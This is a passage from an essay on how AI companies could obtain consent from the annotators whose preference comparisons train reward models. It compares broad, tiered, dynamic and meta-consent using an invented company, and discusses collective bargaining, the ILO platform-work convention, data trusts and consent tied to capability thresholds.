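- inferring the annotators' political views from their choices, to find out whether the assistant has picked up a slant
- training a model to do the rating, so that the company needs far fewer annotators

### A scope clause

Under broad consent, a lot depends on how the company describes the range of uses. If the annotators had agreed to let it improve its products, all four proposals would probably pass. The military licence would hardly count as a use of the comparisons, since the ministry gets a model and never sees the data. A more careful clause could read:

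> The company may use your comparisons to train and test text assistants for the general public, including later models that can do much more than today's. These models may reduce demand for your work. The company may not use your comparisons to learn about you, pass them to anyone else, or supply a model trained on them to armed forces or intelligence services. A committee that includes elected contributors will check each new use against these terms before it starts, and the company will send you a list of uses every year. After three years, the company must get your agreement again before it starts any new training with your comparisons. The same terms bind anyone who buys the company.

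This is roughly deep broad consent with an expiry date. The part about later models can be short. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told the 1,095 people who rated answers that their ratings would help train future language models.

Under this clause, the company can train the successor model, but it has to refuse the ministry and drop the political study unless it gets new consent from the annotators.

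The rating model is harder to classify, because every comparison already helps a reward model to replace some later human judgement. The committee could reasonably decide that a model meant to take over the whole project is an extension of the same use, and the annotators could reasonably disagree. But the company can't claim that nobody foresaw it. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, 36% thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs. The company can warn people about this at the start, which is why the clause mentions it.

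The clause's main weakness is that it treats all 4,000 people alike. An annotator who would be proud to help her country's army cannot do so, and one who objects to chatbots in schools gets no protection. The company also has to give up defence contracts before it knows what they would be worth, and many companies would refuse to sign.

It could leave out the ban and let the committee judge the licence when it came up. The committee would then need a test. According to *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen*, broad consent requires that an administrative framework stays in place and that new research doesn't change the collection's overall aims or governance. The licence would probably fail on both counts, because defence isn't the aim the annotators were given and the committee couldn't see what a ministry did with the model on its own secure computers.

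### Where a general model defeats the tiers

Tiered consent would let each annotator decide these questions for herself. The company could offer five tiers, but it would have to be able to act on a refusal in each of them:

| Tier | What the company must do if she refuses | Can it? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the comparisons to other organisations | Leave hers out of the file | Yes |
| Studying the annotators | Leave her out of the study, and not apply its findings to her | Yes |
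| Training a specialised military model | Leave her comparisons out of that training | Yes, unless the model is built from the general assistant |
| Military use of the general assistant | Train another assistant without her comparisons | Only by paying for a second training run |
| Replacing annotators | Keep her comparisons out of every reward model | Only by giving up the main use of the data |

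Suppose 1,200 annotators accept general training but refuse military use. The company's only assistant uses the same parameters to help a pupil with homework and to summarise an intelligence report for the ministry. Nobody can switch off the influence of the 120,000 comparisons for military users alone.

The company could leave those comparisons out of the assistant altogether, but then someone who objected to one customer would have no influence on a model that everyone else uses. The company could also train a second assistant for the ministry. If it turned the ministry away instead, the other 2,800 people's permission would have no effect.

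A biobank can offer tiers of consent defined by use because it can send a sample to one laboratory and withhold it from another. Such tiers only work if each use has its own study or model, and a general-purpose model is valuable largely because it doesn't need a separate version for each use.

Tiers for feedback should therefore cover what the company can keep separate: who receives the comparisons, whether anyone studies the annotators, and which training runs include their work. Limits on what a general model may do must be the same for everyone, so they belong in the scope clause.

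### A request every month

If the company used dynamic consent and asked about every use, it would send 4,000 people 12 requests each a year, or 48,000 in total. If a request takes five minutes to read and answer, each person would spend only an hour a year on them. At $15 an hour, the median wage in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, paying everyone for that time would cost the company $60,000 a year. It would have to pay the same for a refusal as for an agreement.

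Most of the requests would be informative. The company could name the ministry, explain what the political study was looking for, and say how many annotators it expected to stop hiring. It could say much less about the successor model, because it wouldn't know the model's abilities until after training. If it waited until then to ask, the model would already have been trained on the comparisons, and removing their influence is difficult. Dynamic consent therefore helps least with the successor model, which is the use that makes open-ended consent necessary.

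The bigger difficulty is silence. Suppose 60% of the annotators reply to a request and 90% of those agree:

| Response | People | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 2,160 | 216,000 | 54% |
| Refuse | 240 | 24,000 | 6% |
| No reply | 1,600 | 160,000 | 40% |

The company can use 54% of its data if it treats silence as refusal and 94% if it treats silence as consent. This choice affects nearly seven times as many comparisons as the explicit refusals do. Treating silence as consent is hard to defend here because many of the people who didn't reply will have left the vendor and may never have seen the message.

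The company also loses more data when one reward model has several uses, because it can train the model only on comparisons from people who agreed to every use. With four uses and silence counted as no, 2,160 people remain if the same people agree each time, and about 340 remain if each answer is independent of the others. The true figure would be somewhere in between.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a new use, since the company could cut 12 uses to three by labeling the other nine as updates. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* concludes that a biobank needs much the same independent review board whichever consent model it uses, and the same is true of the company.

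Meta-consent would reduce the number of requests. Suppose three of the 12 uses are sensitive. If 2,800 annotators ask to hear only about those, 800 want to hear about everything and 400 never want to be asked, the company sends 18,000 requests a year instead of 48,000. The company would also need a default for annotators who never chose, but few would need it if the company made the choice part of paid training, before the work starts.

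The categories are a bigger problem. Mikkelsen and colleagues describe someone who gives broad consent to publicly funded health research but wants to be asked about each "dual-use" study, meaning research that also has military applications. That choice is sensible in a biobank, where most studies have no military application. But almost any general-purpose model has some, so an annotator who made the same choice would be asked about every new assistant, and her meta-consent would turn back into dynamic consent for these models.

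### What refusals would do to the model's preferences

Refusals shrink the dataset and can also skew it. People who refuse a use may have different preferences from those who accept it, and the reward model learns only from those who accept.

Suppose half the annotators are doves and half are hawks, and they compare two answers about a border dispute. One answer recommends negotiation and the other a show of force. If 70% of the doves and 40% of the hawks prefer negotiation, it wins with 55% overall. The company then asks everyone about the military licence:

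| Who refuses | Silence means | Prefer negotiation, among those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 55% |
| One in ten of those who reply, all of them doves | Yes | 54% |
| 70% of the doves and 10% of the hawks who reply | Yes | 51% |
| The same | No | 47.5% |

In every case, 60% of each group reply. When few people refuse, the effect is small even if they are all doves. With many refusals and a strict default, the majority flips from negotiation to force. The reward model's score for negotiation goes from about 0.2 above its score for force to about 0.1 below, and training would then push the assistant slightly towards recommending force. The doves refused so that they wouldn't contribute to a military model, but their refusals make the ministry's model more hawkish.

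Experiments with real raters suggest that effects like this exist but are often modest. Ali and colleagues tuned seven models on ratings from different groups. Those tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and liberals and conservatives probably disagree more about gender than about most things people ask a chatbot. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) tuned models separately on labels from Democrats, Republicans and independents. The models agreed with each other more than the raters did, but political differences were still visible. These experiments replaced one group with another, whereas refusals would usually remove only part of a group.

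Ghafouri and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed inconsistent raters from existing data. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, partly because the inconsistent raters tended to err in one direction. The study selected people by consistency rather than by willingness to take part, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

A developer can correct for a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the doves who stayed. But it has to know who the doves are, and the annotators may have refused to let it collect that political information. It could ask people to volunteer their views for this purpose alone, or have an outside statistician calculate the weights without showing the developer anyone's answers.

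### Information, value and duration

The three criteria give a mixed result:

| Model | Information | Value | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, with the scope clause | Good on storage, access and excluded uses | Protects against objections that the clause anticipates, but not unusual ones | Good if the yearly letters arrive and the expiry date holds |
| Tiered | The same, plus a warning about each category | Good for data transfers and studies of annotators; fails for uses of a general model | Weak, because the categories go out of date |
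| Dynamic | Best on customers and purposes; little help with future abilities | Strong for people who read the requests and can afford to refuse | Good while the company can reach people, poor afterwards |
| Meta-consent | Depends on the setting each person chooses | Good for separate uses, but a military category includes nearly every general model | Good for people who revisit their settings |

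None of the consent models gives annotators a way to know what a successor AI will be able to do. Dynamic consent handles values best in principle, but an annotator who still needs work from the vendor may not feel free to refuse. It would help if an outside body collected the answers and gave the company only the usable comparisons, with worker numbers removed.

Of the four models, only broad consent with a strict clause would reliably keep the general assistant away from the ministry. It does so because the drafters decide in advance for everyone, and if they hadn't thought of military customers, it would have done no better than the others.

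### The consent gap

Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin, of the AI company Hugging Face, doubt that any form of individual consent can be enough. In *Can AI be Consentful?* they argue that people can agree to the collection of their data but cannot meaningfully agree to everything a generative model might produce from it. They call this a "consent gap" and trace it to problems of scope, time and lost autonomy.

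Scope is a problem because the possible outputs have no limit. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who agrees to be recorded for audiobooks. The resulting model could make that voice deliver hate speech or endorse a politician. The original permission also becomes less relevant over time, because developers keep changing the model and its outputs may train other models. They call this "consent decay". Finally, they argue that consent can be a trap, because people who agree now may help to build systems that later limit their choices.

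The argument about scope is weaker than it seems. Someone who helps write a dictionary can't foresee the sentences people will write with it, but nobody thinks her agreement was invalid. Similarly, an annotator needs to know the kinds of use, the kinds of customer and who will decide doubtful cases, but she doesn't need to predict every answer a chatbot will give. Pistilli and Trevelin's strongest examples involve voices and faces, where the output, unlike a reward model's score, seems to come from a particular person.

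Some defend broad consent as consent to governance, an argument designed for this difficulty. An annotator who accepts a committee's authority doesn't have to foresee each use, as long as the committee exists and can refuse. The committee can also keep checking new uses long after people have forgotten the consent form, which partly addresses the problem of time. But it can't remove the annotator's comparisons from models the company has already trained.

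The argument about autonomy fits the rating model very well. The annotators agree to the work, the committee finds the use within scope, and the resulting model makes it harder for them to earn a living or turn down the next contract. This could happen even if governance worked perfectly. But it isn't obvious that the consent was defective. People often agree to work that makes them less necessary, such as training a successor, and they can fairly ask for notice and a share of the gains. The scope clause gives the annotators notice, but they would have to negotiate for a share.

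Pistilli and Trevelin are closer to the governance defence than their title suggests. They want companies and regulators to take over much of the responsibility that now falls on individuals. They also discuss a proposal by the ethicist Catherine Flick to treat informed consent as a waiver of certain normal expectations. On that view, the priority is to set clear limits that developers must respect, whatever people click. This leaves a much smaller gap in theory, but few developers have a body with the authority to enforce such limits.

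### How feedback differs from a biobank

The governance defence is more likely to succeed for a biobank than for the invented company. Melham and colleagues mention ethics committee review, peer review and funder approval as steps a researcher may have to pass before getting samples. The company had none of these before it set up its committee, and it could abolish the committee if the contract allowed. Outsiders may not even know whom to ask. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they had used to develop their models.

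The public benefit is also harder to establish than it is for a biobank. A good general assistant might help more people than most biobank studies, but the company decides who gets it and at what price, while biobank researchers usually publish their findings for anyone to build on. A company that wants people to accept less control for the public's sake should have to show that the public benefits, for instance by giving hospitals or universities cheap access.

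Pay makes the biggest difference to how freely people choose. A biobank donor who refuses loses nothing. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 86% of the data workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and a quarter relied on public assistance. (A union's survey may attract people with complaints, so these figures could be too high for the industry as a whole.)

The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) describes Katya, a pseudonymous writer who had lost content marketing work to AI and then took a job training it through the data company Mercor because she needed money to rent a flat. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. The project paused after two days and was then cancelled. She accepted another offer that came one Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She liked the work and thought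 the pay was good, but she had little power to negotiate a clause about future models.

Feedback is less likely than genetic data to identify the person who gave it. Unlike a genome, a hundred choices between chatbot answers don't permanently identify a person or reveal anything about their relatives, though written reasons for those choices may be more revealing.

Patterns in a person's choices can still be used to infer things about them. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) grouped annotators by how they labelled text and found that the groups differed in their typical demographic features. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports that seemingly harmless survey answers predicted annotators' race and gender much better than chance. Neither paper inferred politics from comparisons of chatbot answers, but Ali and colleagues found differences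 between liberals and conservatives that suggest somebody could try. The company might also avoid ethics review by removing the names and giving the data to a separate team, a loophole that Kaushik and colleagues describe.

So feedback is usually less sensitive than a biological sample, but the people who supply it have less protection when they consent, and more secure storage would do little to change that.

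### Bargaining

If annotators can't refuse individually, they might have more success acting collectively. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want AI companies and their contractors to let data workers bargain collectively without fear of breaking a non-disclosure agreement. Kane (2026) argues in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that individual ways of opting out rest on false choices, and gives organised resistance as one alternative.

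The closest model comes from film and television. Under the contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, a producer who wants to use an actor's digital replica must provide a "reasonably specific description" of the use. The producer needs new consent for each different project or kind of use, and if the producer's company fails, whoever buys its assets takes on these obligations. 23andMe's customers had much weaker protection.

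Much of this could go into an annotation contract. But a replica belongs to one recognisable actor, and a film is a separate project with a beginning and an end. For a general assistant trained on 4,000 people's work, asking for consent for each project would have the same problem as tiered consent.

Unions have also negotiated over AI replacing their members. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recounts that the Writers Guild of America won a rule in 2023 that studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that, in the union's 2026 agreement, producers state that they don't intend to use wholly synthetic performers in human roles unless it would bring "significant additional value". Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of the votes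 were in favour of the deal. The clause leaves producers a lot of room, but it gives performers more protection than most annotators have.

A contract could deal with the political study more simply. Public Services International's *Digital Bargaining Hub* includes a clause from a Canadian public employees' union that bars an employer from collecting, using or disclosing employees' personal information without their express consent, unless the law requires it. A version for annotators would have to state that personal information includes anything inferred from their ratings.

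Actors and writers can strike, and studios find it hard to replace them all. But annotators work alone, often in different countries and usually as contractors. The Nation (2025) reports that Kenyan workers who had rated content for OpenAI and Meta lost their jobs when they tried to organise.

They do have one source of bargaining power, because comparisons become outdated and developers keep needing new ones. The rating model would weaken that power, so a union should probably negotiate about the model first.

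A new treaty may help a little. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted the first international standard for platform work, which covers both employees and the self-employed, according to Eurofound (2026). The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (ILO, 2026) applies to online work, requires countries to respect collective bargaining, and gives workers a right to have their personal data erased, subject to record-keeping laws.

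The convention requires platforms to process workers' data for the legitimate purpose for which they collected it, but forbids further processing only where it is incompatible with the rights in the convention. The convention doesn't mention a right to choose what one's work trains. No article requires a platform to name its client, and countries have to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

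The convention binds only countries that ratify it and can't come into force before June 2027. Bot Populi reports that the United States voted against it and that India and the United Kingdom were among 14 governments that abstained.

### Committee seats and data trusts

Thompson and McNamee hold that the committee governing a biobank should include participants, and the invented clause is based on this idea. Elected annotators would notice things that managers might miss. For example, an engineer may see the political study as a routine check for bias, while an annotator is more likely to ask who else will see the results.

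A seat gives annotators little power if they can't share information or win votes, though. The company would want the members to sign confidentiality agreements, which would stop them from telling the people who elected them about a planned licence. One or two annotators on a committee of ten would also lose any vote that mattered to the company. A veto over a short list of uses, such as studies of the annotators, would give them more power than a general right to attend.

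In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that people who produce information authorise a trusted intermediary outside the company to negotiate with AI developers over permitted uses, reporting and future payment. They write mainly about journalists, researchers and artists, but they also want consumers and communities to pool the information they generate. This is close to what others call a data trust.

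The intermediary would replace 48,000 requests a year to the 4,000 annotators with 12 negotiations, and it could hire people who understand the technology. But it would have to control the comparisons. If the annotators have already signed over all their rights, the intermediary has nothing to withhold, so annotators need to join before the work starts.

There is also a legal risk, because competition law may treat an agreement among independent contractors as a cartel. This is one reason Vincent and colleagues ask governments for explicit exemptions. An intermediary speaks for a majority, so an annotator who objects to the ministry when most of the others want the money still needs a way to withhold her own comparisons.

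### Expiry dates and capability thresholds

Custers proposed expiry dates for consent in 2016, in work that Pistilli and Trevelin cite. The European data protection authorities suggest considering such dates for research. With an expiry date, the company would send far fewer requests than with dynamic consent. A three-year limit would mean 4,000 requests every third year, or about 1,333 a year on average.

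At the same reply and agreement rates, and with silence counting as no, 2,160 people would remain after the first renewal and about 1,170 after the second. A developer could probably accept this, because old comparisons lose much of their value anyway. An expiry date also helps people who have forgotten they took part, since they are left out of new training without having to do anything.

But a date is unrelated to what worries people. The company could sign the military licence in the first month, or go three years without proposing anything controversial. It would make more sense to ask again when something important changes, most obviously the AI system's abilities. In a shorter article of the same name from July 2025, Pistilli imagines permission that changes with an AI system, with people involved in the decision when it gains new abilities. She doesn't specify which abilities or how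 to measure them.

The contract could require the company to ask again before using the comparisons for any model above a set threshold, such as being able to complete a skilled person's full day of work without help. Each crossing would require 4,000 requests, which annotators would get when the situation had meaningfully changed. This is the only proposal here that addresses the successor model directly.

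Developers measure most abilities after training, so by the time a model is found to be over the threshold, it has already been trained on the comparisons of anyone who now refuses. The company could instead forecast the model's abilities and ask before training whenever it seemed likely to cross the threshold. If a model crossed it unexpectedly, the company would have to hold the model back until it had asked, and if anyone refused, either retrain without their comparisons or not release the model. The expense would give the company a strong reason to report low test scores, so someone else would have to run the tests.

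A threshold also does nothing about the ministry or the political study, since both could go ahead with the model the company already has.
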